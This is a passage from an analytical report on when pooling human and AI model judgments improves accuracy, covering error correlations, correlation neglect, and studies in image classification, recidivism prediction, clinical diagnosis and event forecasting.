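((1 − α)²σ_H² + (1 + α)²σ_A²) / 4,

where σ_H and σ_A are the error standard deviations of the person and the model. With values of 15 and 10, the average has an MSE of 81 if the person does not copy and 73 if α is 0.6. The lowest possible value is 69, at α = 0.38, which is exactly what the best weights on the private forecasts would have achieved. The person's copying corrects the equal weights, which had given too much influence to the less accurate forecast. Too much copying overshoots, and above α = 0.77 the average is worse than it would have been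 without any copying.

If the private errors have a covariance of c, this adds (1 − α²)c/2 to the MSE. With an error correlation of 0.3, the average without copying has an MSE of 104, which is worse than the model's 100. Copying with α = 0.53 reduces the MSE to 87, which is again what the best weights on the private forecasts would achieve. An experiment that compared only equal averages would seem to show that seeing the model's forecast had turned a harmful human contribution into a useful one. To test whether exposure had improved people's judgment, the experimenters would need to compare the result with the best-weighted combination of forecasts made separately.

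### Correlation neglect

Fitted weights account for shared evidence, but people who combine predictions themselves may not. They may treat overlapping evidence as independent, which is called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who has read a test result might count it again when an AI system's recommendation reflects the same result. Nalisnick and colleagues found similar double counting in a combination rule.

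Amin and colleagues split the effect of giving someone an AI's prediction into two parts:

improvement over the person alone = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it.

For squared error, the penalty is the average squared difference between the person's final forecast and the best forecast anyone could make from the same information. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. Someone who used the information perfectly would have no penalty, so the AI's prediction could never harm them.

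In one setting, the person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knows beforehand. If a guess based only on that background knowledge has an MSE of 100, the person alone has an MSE of 50. Suppose an AI system with an MSE of 71 gives its prediction to this person, who already has 67% of its evidence. With perfect use of the prediction, the AI's new information would reduce the person's MSE by 1.3, to 48.7. A person who treats the AI's evidence as independent instead has an MSE of 51.0, which is 2.3 higher than with perfect use and slightly worse than forecasting without the AI.

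Whether the AI helps such a person depends on how accurate it is and how much it overlaps with what they know. In this setting, overlap is low below 0.5, middle from 0.5 to 0.75, and high above 0.75. The table applies the formulas of Amin and colleagues to one value from each range.

| Overlap coefficient λ | Person alone is best if the AI's MSE is | Person using the AI is best if the AI's MSE is | AI alone is best if its MSE is |
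|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low) | never | above 39 | below 39 |
| 0.67 (middle) | above 60 | between 48 and 60 | below 48 |
| 0.85 (high) | above 50 | never | below 50 |

When λ is below 0.5, more of the AI's evidence is new to the person than repeated, and even a weak AI improves their forecast. At middle overlap, a weak AI makes the forecast worse, and the person using the AI beats both the person alone and the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy falls within a narrow range. At high overlap, this complementarity is impossible at any level of AI accuracy, so the best choice is whichever of the two is more accurate alone.

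As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with a person at every level of overlap. Amin and colleagues attribute this entirely to misuse, since a person who allowed for the overlap would always add something. Their conclusion therefore depends on people never learning to discount repeated evidence. A fixed combination rule could also avoid the loss of accuracy, provided the person records a forecast that the rule can weight.

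Some evidence suggests that professionals neglect correlation. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists did not account for the correlation between their own information and an AI's predictions. But the radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, whereas Amin and colleagues assume that people know exactly how accurate each source is. Neglecting correlation and distrusting the AI can partly cancel. In the example with 67% overlap, the best weight on the AI's prediction is less than half the weight given by someone who neglects correlation, so a person who also halved that weight out of distrust would end up close to the best forecast.

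## Measured correlation between human and model errors

So far, this report has assumed a value for the correlation between a person's errors and a model's. Several studies have measured it, but they use different kinds of correlation, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### People and image classifiers

The most complete analysis is by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 classes, such as bears, ovens and boats, and distorted each one at four levels of noise, which gave 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional neural networks, now an old technology, classified all the images. The researchers had retrained them on the noisy images to varying degrees, so that some were less accurate than people and some more.

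They then estimated a "latent correlation." Their statistical model assumes that each judge, human or machine, has an internal score for every possible label and usually picks the label with the highest score. The latent correlation measures how strongly two judges' scores vary together for a given true label, so it plays the same role as the error correlation ρ. A classifier's scores can be read directly, but a person's have to be inferred from one answer and one confidence rating, so estimates involving people are less certain.

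At the lowest noise level, the latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Images that were hard for one person therefore tended to be hard for other people, but much less so for classifiers. All six people were right and highly confident on some images that at most one of the five classifiers got right, and at least four classifiers were right on other images that at most one person got right.

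Steyvers and colleagues also worked out how large a difference in accuracy a pair can tolerate. Call a judge's strength the distance between the average score of the right label and that of the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the scores. If a person has strength h, a classifier has strength m and their latent correlation is ρ, the best combination of the two has a squared strength of

(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

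For two judges who both have strength s, the formula simplifies to 2s²/(1 + ρ). To compare it with their data, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for a person and a classifier, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers. With those values, combining two equally strong judges raises strength by 23% if they are a person and a classifier, 11% if both are people and 8% if both are classifiers.

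Their definition of complementarity is stricter than the one used elsewhere in this report. A person and a classifier together must beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers, not just a person alone and a classifier alone. The table shows how similar in strength the person and the classifier must be to pass this test at different latent correlations, if both get positive weights and the other two correlations stay at 0.62 and 0.71.

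| Latent correlation between person and classifier | Person's strength as a multiple of the classifier's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 to 2.06 |
| 0.33 | 0.72 to 1.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 to 1.01 |

The test is nearly impossible to pass at a correlation of 0.6, which is almost as high as the correlation between two people. Across 320 comparisons, Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs did better only when the difference in accuracy fell within a relatively narrow range. AlexNet, one of the classifiers, was sometimes so inaccurate that a person would have done better paired with another person.

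The usual definition is easier to meet. By the same formula, the weaker judge should get a positive weight whenever the ratio of its strength to the stronger judge's is above ρ. This is the same threshold as for numerical forecasts, with strengths in place of error sizes. At a correlation of 0.33, a person with half the classifier's strength would still improve on the classifier alone, though a second classifier would improve on it more.

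### Reoffending and the limits of disagreement

Many studies record only whether each judge was right or wrong on each case. The correlation between two such records is called φ (phi). It is 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same cases, and 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared human predictions with those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The human predictions came from Dressel and Farid, who had asked online workers whether each of 1,000 defendants would reoffend within two years. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and Tan and colleagues averaged their answers into one score and converted it to a yes-or-no prediction.

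| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Workers right | 49.0% | 15.9% |
| Workers wrong | 16.2% | 18.9% |

These figures give a φ of about 0.29. Tan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.52 between the workers' scores and COMPAS scores, but this correlation measures agreement about who is risky, not shared error.

COMPAS and the workers were each right about 65% of the time, and someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 81% of the time. That gap doesn't necessarily mean there is much room for improvement, because when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them has to be right. COMPAS and the workers disagreed on 32% of defendants. If the outcomes in those cases had been coin flips, each would have been right on about 16% of all defendants, which is almost exactly the share each got right.

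Tan and colleagues tested whether anything could distinguish the cases COMPAS got right from those the workers got right. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so guessing gives 0.5. Among defendants on whom COMPAS and the workers disagreed, COMPAS had an AUC of 0.49 and the workers 0.56. The best combination reached 0.60, but a model that used the workers' scores and the defendants' characteristics without COMPAS reached 0.59, a difference well within the margin of error.

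The workers had little chance to contribute anything new because they saw only seven facts about each defendant, plus race in one version, and both they and COMPAS relied heavily on age and the number of previous offences. A judge in a courtroom has more information, and the workers were not experts, so the result is weak evidence about whether judges' errors differ from those of COMPAS in more useful ways.

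### Newer models on safety tasks

The largest recent measurement is by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 questions like those that arise when people supervise AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive, whether a plan for a robot is unsafe, and whether a factual claim is correct. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini answered the same questions.

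The committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. The committees were right on 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both figures would have been 62.5%. The correlation between errors (φ) was 0.41 for pairs of a committee and a model, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini.

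Always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. These questions had settled answers, unlike predictions about reoffending, so the disagreements were not mostly due to chance. But it was hard to know which source to believe, and the selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy on average.

Two features of the study limit how far the φ of 0.41 generalises. First, Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models still make mistakes, keeping only those where a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model was already right 95.8% of the time, so even a person who corrected every error could add only 4.2 percentage points. Second, the 0.41 pools eight sets of questions. If some sets were easier for both people and models, this would raise φ even if their errors were unrelated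 within each set. Results also varied by subject. Committees corrected relatively many model errors on questions about deception, while on questions about bias and fairness the models were much more often the only ones that were right.

The φ of 0.41 is not directly comparable with Steyvers and colleagues' 0.4 from 2022, which is a latent correlation. φ uses only whether each judge was right or wrong, not how close each came, so it is usually lower than the latent correlation behind it. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, a φ of 0.41 at these accuracies corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.6, and the 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini corresponds to about 0.8. The tasks are too different to show that people's and models' errors have become more alike since 2022, but the two studies give no reason to think that the correlation has stayed the same.

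Human and model errors can be much less correlated. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a majority vote of 48 experts with two small language models fine-tuned to judge research pitches. On 89 management pitches, both were right on 24, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. That gives a φ of 0.03, although with so few pitches the true value could easily be 0.2 higher or lower.

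The experts were right on 42% of the pitches and the models on 63%. The experts' errors were almost unrelated to the models'. But when exactly one side was right, it was the models 71% of the time, so siding with the experts in every disagreement would have introduced far more errors than it corrected.

### GPT-5 models and human forecasters

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and model errors in numerical forecasts. The correlation was 0.96 between expert forecasters and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench. It was 0.22 between people and the smaller GPT-5-mini when predicting the size of effects in 43 survey experiments from a programme called TESS.

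The ForecastBench figure is hard to trust. The experts had an MSE of 0.514 and GPT-5 had 0.451, while someone who answered 50% to every question would have had 0.25. Expert forecasters would have to be confidently wrong most of the time to do that badly. Byun and Wilder do not explain the figure, but they report that a linear recalibration of the experts' forecasts reduces the MSE to 0.154, so at worst the forecasts contained a correctable error.

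In another result from the same paper, GPT-5's MSE fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when it was told to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. That instruction should not halve a model's error. One possible explanation is that "yes" and "no" were swapped for many of the outcomes.

In the earlier example, two people forecast events that had either a 20% or an 80% chance of happening, and irreducible noise alone gave their errors a correlation of 0.89. If the outcomes were recorded the wrong way round, and the two kinds of event were equally common, the same forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.53 and 0.55 and an error correlation of 0.96. A correlation of 0.96 could therefore arise without the experts and GPT-5 sharing any errors of judgment, though this does not prove that Byun and Wilder's data contain such a mistake.

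Even with correct data, irreducible noise would raise the correlation on ForecastBench, where each event either happens or doesn't. Chance affects the results of survey experiments less, because each effect is an average over many participants. The gap between 0.96 and 0.22 therefore doesn't show that people and models think more alike about world events than about experiments.

In the experiments, the model was the weaker predictor, with an MSE of 0.0285 compared with 0.0104 for people. If neither had much bias, the best weight for the model is positive at any error correlation below 0.60, and the measured correlation was 0.22. At that correlation, the best weight for the model is 0.21, which gives the combined forecast an MSE about 14% lower than the people's.

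Most of that gain, however, comes from recalibrating the people's forecasts, which halved their MSE to 0.00524 without using the model at all. Adding the model's forecasts with Byun and Wilder's cautious rule then reduced the MSE only to 0.00510, a further 3%.

### Asking a model to think differently

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions. The table shows the results for the survey experiments, with every MSE multiplied by 1,000. The recalibrated human forecasts alone had an MSE of 5.24 on this scale.

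| Instruction to GPT-5-mini | Model's MSE | Error correlation with people | MSE of people and model combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forecast | 28.5 | 0.22 | 5.10 |
| Predict people's error and correct for it | 23.0 | 0.18 | 5.20 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 18.5 | 0.21 | 5.19 |
| Take a contrarian view | 35.1 | −0.34 | 4.90 |

The contrarian forecasts were the least accurate, but they reduced the MSE of the human forecasts the most, by 6%, which was more than twice the reduction from the standard forecasts. The most accurate version of the model, which reasoned differently from its own first attempt, reduced it by only 1%. The algebra predicts this effect, but the differences are small and come from only 43 experiments, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

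Among 12 combinations of instruction and dataset, only the contrarian instruction on the experiments made the correlation negative. On ForecastBench, the same instruction lowered the correlation to 0.50, although the problem with the data makes that hard to interpret. Some other instructions raised the correlation. When GPT-5 read a person's reasoning and was told to reason differently, the correlation rose from 0.963 to 0.985. When it saw a summary of the human forecasts and was told to correct for their likely error, the correlation rose to 0.995. Showing a model what people think can evidently pull its forecasts toward theirs, even when it is told to move away from them.

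A correlation measured on one topic may not apply to another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for people and the model on all but one topic and tested them on the remaining topic. For experiments on immigration attitudes, these weights gave an MSE about six times as high as weights fitted on that topic. For experiments on how the framing of an issue affects opinion, the two MSEs were almost the same. Nothing they measured reliably predicted which topics the weights would do poorly on.

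### Errors shared between language models

If a second model made very different errors from the first, there would be less reason to involve a person. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how closely errors were correlated among three language models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error correlations for the three pairs were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. The models might have learned some of the answers in training, so Spiro also calculated the average without the questions that all three got right with extreme confidence. It was 0.78.

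Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". By Clemen and Winkler's formula, three equally accurate sources with this correlation provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. But combining them can still help. Claude was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.182 for Gemini. Spiro's figures imply that a simple average of the two would have scored about 0.150, 7% better than Claude alone.

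Some of the 0.77 correlation comes from irreducible noise. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so the noise can't have been larger than that. Subtracting 0.084 from the models' shared and individual error variances, after correcting each model for bias, leaves a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between the models' avoidable errors was therefore between 0.5 and 0.77. These shared errors included a tendency to overestimate how likely events were.

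Spiro says that error correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make the models three to five times as correlated as people. The range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, and Spiro doesn't say how they measured the correlations or on what kind of question. Other studies found higher correlations, which makes the range an unlikely benchmark. Elliott found that error correlations between professional economic forecasters were seldom below 0.4 and often close to 1, and Steyvers and colleagues estimated a latent correlation of 0.7 between people looking at images. On yes-or-no questions, noise alone can push the correlation above 0.3. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. Spiro doesn't report those, or the correlation between the models' errors and the crowd's on individual questions.

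*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that forecasts by several more recent models on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament are still highly correlated. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts were the least correlated with the others'.

More accurate models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. If this pattern holds as models improve, adding a second leading model will correct fewer of the first one's mistakes, and people could remain useful because they make different errors, even as they fall behind in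 accuracy. None of these studies has tracked whether people's errors are also becoming more like the models' over time.

### The measurements side by side

For numerical forecasts, the threshold is the ratio of the two error standard deviations, estimated in the table from the reported error sizes. For right-or-wrong answers, whether combining helps depends on the kind of disagreement and the judges' confidence, as well as on φ and the two accuracies.

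| Domain | Who was compared | Measure | Value | Threshold for a gain met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs (Steyvers and colleagues) | Person and image classifier | Latent correlation | About 0.4 | Yes, if their strengths were similar |
| Reoffending (Tan and colleagues) | Group of 20 workers and COMPAS | φ | 0.29 | Study does not allow an answer; gains from tested combinations were within the margin of error |
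| AI safety tasks (Shi and colleagues) | Committee of three people and a language model | φ | 0.41 | Study does not allow an answer; tested selection rules gained nothing on average |
| Management pitches (*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*) | Majority of 48 experts and two fine-tuned models | φ | 0.03 | Study does not allow an answer |
| World events, ForecastBench (Byun and Wilder) | Expert forecasters and GPT-5 | Error correlation | 0.96 | Study does not allow an answer, because the error sizes are implausible |
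| Survey experiments (Byun and Wilder) | People and GPT-5-mini | Error correlation | 0.22 | Yes, if biases were small; the limit is about 0.60, and the model is the weaker predictor |
| World events, Metaculus (Spiro) | Pairs of language models | Error correlation | 0.77 on average | Yes for each pair of models; no figure for people and models |

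## Tests that pool separately made human and model judgments

A low error correlation shows only that combining forecasts could help. To test whether it does, several studies have used a fixed rule to combine judgments that people and a model had already made separately.

Blattberg and Hoch's 1990 study is the best-known early example. It covered five forecasting situations, two involving catalogue sales at clothing companies and three involving coupon redemption rates for packaged goods. Combining the model's and manager's forecasts raised R² by 16% over the better of the two in cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model on some cases and test it on others. Blattberg and Hoch also proposed weighting the model and the manager equally, a rule that needs no track record.

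They averaged the model's and the manager's separate forecasts themselves, whereas Weinberg's arts managers started from the model's forecast and revised it.

### Adding people to image classifiers and language models

In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers tested their rule for combining a classifier's probabilities with a person's answer. They used 70% of the images to set the rule's parameters and the other 30% to score it. Nalisnick and colleagues later criticised the rule for assuming independence.

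| Images | People's error rate | Classifier's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, 10 classes | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| Distorted photographs, 16 classes | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The combination made over a third fewer errors than people alone, although the classifier was less accurate than people in both rows. Combining the two also worked with classifiers that were more accurate than people.

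Ten labelled images were enough to set the rule's parameters. It needs so few because its initial estimate of people's accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on its training images, and this estimate changes only as evidence accumulates. Shrinking an estimated weight toward a preset one works the same way. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the classifier's answer, without its probabilities, the combination failed on the ordinary photographs, roughly as one would expect from the argument about two bare votes.

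Nalisnick and colleagues also scaled one classifier's confidence up and down without changing any of its answers. When its confidence was far too high, the combined error rate approached the classifier's own, because the person's answer could no longer change the combined answer. When its confidence was far too low, the combined error rate approached the person's. Properly calibrated probabilities did better than either extreme, although the best-calibrated version was never quite the best one to combine with people.

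Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, focused on people who were less accurate than the models. One of their tasks used the most distorted photographs, on which most classifiers beat people. In the other, BrainBench, the task is to tell the real summary of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. Neuroscientists gave 503 answers to 100 such questions. Three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, all answered the same questions more accurately than the neuroscientists.

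To combine the answers, Yáñez and colleagues coded each one as +1 or −1, depending on which version it favoured, and multiplied it by the confidence behind it. A logistic regression then chose a weight for each team member:

log-odds of the first version = w₁ × (answer × confidence)₁ + w₂ × (answer × confidence)₂ + …

This resembles the log-odds rule for independent judges, but the regression fits its weights to cases that all the members answered, so it can avoid double counting.

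In cross-validated tests, adding a person raised the accuracy of every team of models on both tasks. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and used only the answers, adding a person no longer reliably helped on BrainBench. On the photographs, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams that included a person.

These results show that people who are somewhat less accurate than a model can improve its predictions, but not that they could improve those of the best models available. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not the leaders on BrainBench, and the set of questions on which the gap between people and models was smaller, because they thought a vastly superior model might leave people with nothing to contribute. Their very small p-values also overstate the evidence, because the teams being compared share members and answered the same 100 questions.

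### Physicians and language models as joint diagnosticians

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. The study used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on medical cases and see the correct diagnosis only after submitting their own. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, received the same descriptions, and each listed its five most likely diagnoses.

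A program first matched different names for the same disease. The rule then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = sum over everyone who listed it of (their weight ÷ the rank they gave it).

Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared a single weight. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their list in 49% of cases, and the models did so in 34% to 54%. Four of the five models beat the average physician. Adding a physician to the models still improved accuracy, even when all five were combined, and the least accurate models gained the most. The results held across the five most common medical specialties in the data.

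When the model with the fewest misses left out the correct diagnosis, a physician had listed it 30% of the time. The figures imply a correlation between misses (φ) of about 0.3, similar to the one between online workers and COMPAS. The correct diagnosis was on at least one of the two lists in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model's list alone, so adding one physician could gain only ten percentage points, even with a perfect rule for combining the lists.

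A list of five also makes it easier for a weaker judge to help. Suppose the physician's weight is 0.6 and the model's is 1. A diagnosis that only the physician lists, in first place, scores 0.6. That is enough to replace the model's fifth choice, which scores 0.2, but not to outrank its first, which scores 1. If the physician's first choice is the model's second, however, it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and moves to the top. The physician can therefore add a diagnosis while removing only the model's lowest-ranked one, and can decide between the model's own candidates when they are close.

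Comparing solo accuracies somewhat favours the models, because they always listed five diagnoses and a physician could list only one. All five models are more than two years old, and the gain from pooling was smaller for the better ones. The study is good evidence that physicians and those models made different mistakes, but a newer model may not miss the diagnoses that physicians supplied.

### A test in which pooling failed

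*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compares people's and models' predictions about 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The people and models ranked the projects by how much money they expected each to raise. They did this while fundraising was still under way, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. Accuracy was measured by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

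The best of three business-school-trained experts scored 0.45, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Their combined rankings scored 0.67, which was worse than the model alone.

Different weights would hardly have helped. If the combination was a simple average, these figures imply that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. A noisy copy of Gemini's ranking that correlated with the original at 0.58 would score about 0.43 (0.58 × 0.74). The expert's 0.45 was only slightly better, so even the best weights would have left the combined score at 0.74, the same as Gemini's alone.

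The expert had little chance to know anything extra, because everyone worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries, which left out the project's name and its progress so far. An investor who had met the founders might have contributed more. With only 30 projects, the estimates are also imprecise.

The results also depend on the measure used. A group of 346 people with managerial experience, each comparing a few pairs of projects, had a rank correlation of only 0.19. Yet the five projects the group ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best expert's choices. The group was poor at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which might matter more to an investor. Choosing the best human by rank correlation excluded the people who were best at spotting those successes.

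### When the model is the weaker forecaster

The algebra also applies when the model is the less accurate of the two. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that forecasts world events. Several language-model agents search the news and forecast separately, another agent investigates their disagreements, and a final step moves the resulting probability away from 50% to correct the models' tendency to forecast too close to it.

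Alur and colleagues compared the model's forecasts with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A contract's price serves as a probability that pools the traders' judgments. To combine the two forecasts, they chose the nonnegative weights, summing to one, that gave the lowest Brier score. They scored the combined forecast on each question using weights fitted to all the other questions.

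| Questions | AI system's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Weight on the AI system (95% interval) | Combined Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI system was less accurate than the market, but the combination beat both. The interval for the AI system's weight excludes zero, which is evidence that its forecasts added information to the price. The figures imply an error correlation of about 0.81, which is high but below the limit of 0.94 for errors this similar in size. A plain average would have scored about 0.107, so the gain didn't depend on finding precise weights.

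The combination reduced the market's Brier score by only about 4%, so small flaws in the data matter. The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. If the interval was calculated as though the questions were independent, it is too narrow.

The news searches may also have returned articles written after the event. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed something about the outcome. Under their most pessimistic assumption about the affected questions, the system's ForecastBench score worsened by only 0.0007, while combining forecasts improved the score on the market questions by about 0.005. Such leaks were impossible in a test on 64 markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts. It scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but 64 questions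 are too few to show which is better.

In the table's second row, adding the market price did not improve the AI system's forecasts, probably because the system had already used it. The system's score of 0.075 matches that of the version Alur and colleagues gave the market price, while a version without the price scored 0.085. If it had already used the price, the slight loss from combining comes only from having to estimate a weight from 76 questions.

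*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, found that leading language models added almost no information to a heavily traded market's price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models did not add more. The Bridgewater system may have done better because of its extensive news searches, since its accuracy fell sharply without them. According to the preprint, the weight from this kind of regression is also too noisy to use for ranking forecasters.

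### Does the person know something the model's inputs lack?

A person's forecast may receive a positive weight because the person has evidence the model lacks, or because the model makes poor use of inputs they share. In the image studies, the gain must come mostly from the model's poor use of shared inputs, since people and classifiers saw the same pictures. A better classifier could remove that kind of gain, but improving a model cannot make up for evidence missing from its inputs.

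*Auditing for Human Expertise*, a 2023 paper by Rohan Alur and different co-authors, offers a way to test for the first explanation using pairs of cases with identical model inputs. Suppose two patients have identical records, but a doctor predicts that only one will need treatment. No model using only those records could tell the patients apart. If the doctor is right about such pairs more often than chance would allow, the doctor must be using information that isn't in the records.

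The test randomly swaps the doctor's two predictions within each pair, recalculates the total error, and repeats this many times. If the doctor has no extra information, the real predictions should do no better than the shuffled ones. Only pairs with different predictions and different outcomes affect the result. With 20 such pairs, a doctor with no extra information would get 10 right on average, and 15 or more right only 2% of the time.

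Alur and co-authors applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They found that the doctors used information that a standard risk score did not include, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions. This is direct evidence of the kind of private information that can improve a combined forecast.

Exact matches are rare, so the test relies on near matches, and small differences between the paired patients could explain some of the doctors' success. Passing the test doesn't show how much a combined forecast would gain. A person who fails it may still be useful, because people can correct a model that handles its inputs badly. The encompassing regression is the better test of whether someone improves a particular model, while the paired test is more useful for judging whether they could still improve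 a better one.

### Who is the weaker forecaster now

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. In the summer 2026 results, published on December 1, the team of ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This means the professionals typically gave about 0.3% more probability to what happened, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points, or about 22% more probability.

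The best individual human forecasters still outperform the AI systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous tournament.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

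The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from those results and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly reuse market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. It matters more for combining forecasts than for ranking forecasters, because a system that copies the market price adds nothing for someone who can already look it up.

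Neither professional forecasters nor AI systems are clearly weaker at present. This is the most favourable situation for combining them, because a plain average is then the best combination. It reduces the MSE by 10% at an error correlation of 0.8 and by 5% at 0.9. A direct test would average the professionals' and the AI systems' probabilities on the same tournament questions. The Kickstarter study pooled people's judgments with those of recent models, but its experts had no proven record as forecasters.

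### Whether a second model would do as well

A second model can usually provide a second opinion on a model's forecast at lower cost than a person can. A person's contribution should therefore be judged by whether it improves the forecast more than a second model's would.

Suppose two models each have an MSE of 100 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them lowers the MSE to 90. Combining the first model with a person whose MSE is 225, using the best weights, lowers it at least as much if their errors have a correlation of about 0.36 or less. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has an MSE of 95, and the person helps at least as much as the second model at a correlation of about 0.46 or less. A person can therefore be much less accurate than a second model and still improve the forecast more, but only if the person's errors are clearly less correlated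 with the first model's errors than the second model's are.

When Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the person's answers with those of a second image classifier, the combination was often no better than the better classifier alone. They suspected that the two classifiers' predictions were too similar. This fits the estimates of Steyvers and colleagues, who found higher latent correlations between two classifiers than between a person and a classifier.

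The medical study's results were broadly similar. The combination of all five language models ranked the correct diagnosis first about as often as the best single model did, but its lists of five diagnoses were better. Adding physicians improved the combination further, so they contributed something the models had not. Zöller and colleagues also found that adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

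When forecasting world events, how much a second model helps depends heavily on which model it is. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* uses a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while bringing in a smaller model specially trained for forecasting gained about 2.7. Removing Grok 4 from the best five-forecast combination lowered its score by about 1.7 points, compared with less than 0.1 for removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. A sufficiently different model can thus provide some of the diversity that would otherwise be a reason to include human forecasts.

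Adding more models to a pool does not guarantee a better forecast. In the summer Metaculus tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, although the ten best systems had nearly matched them.

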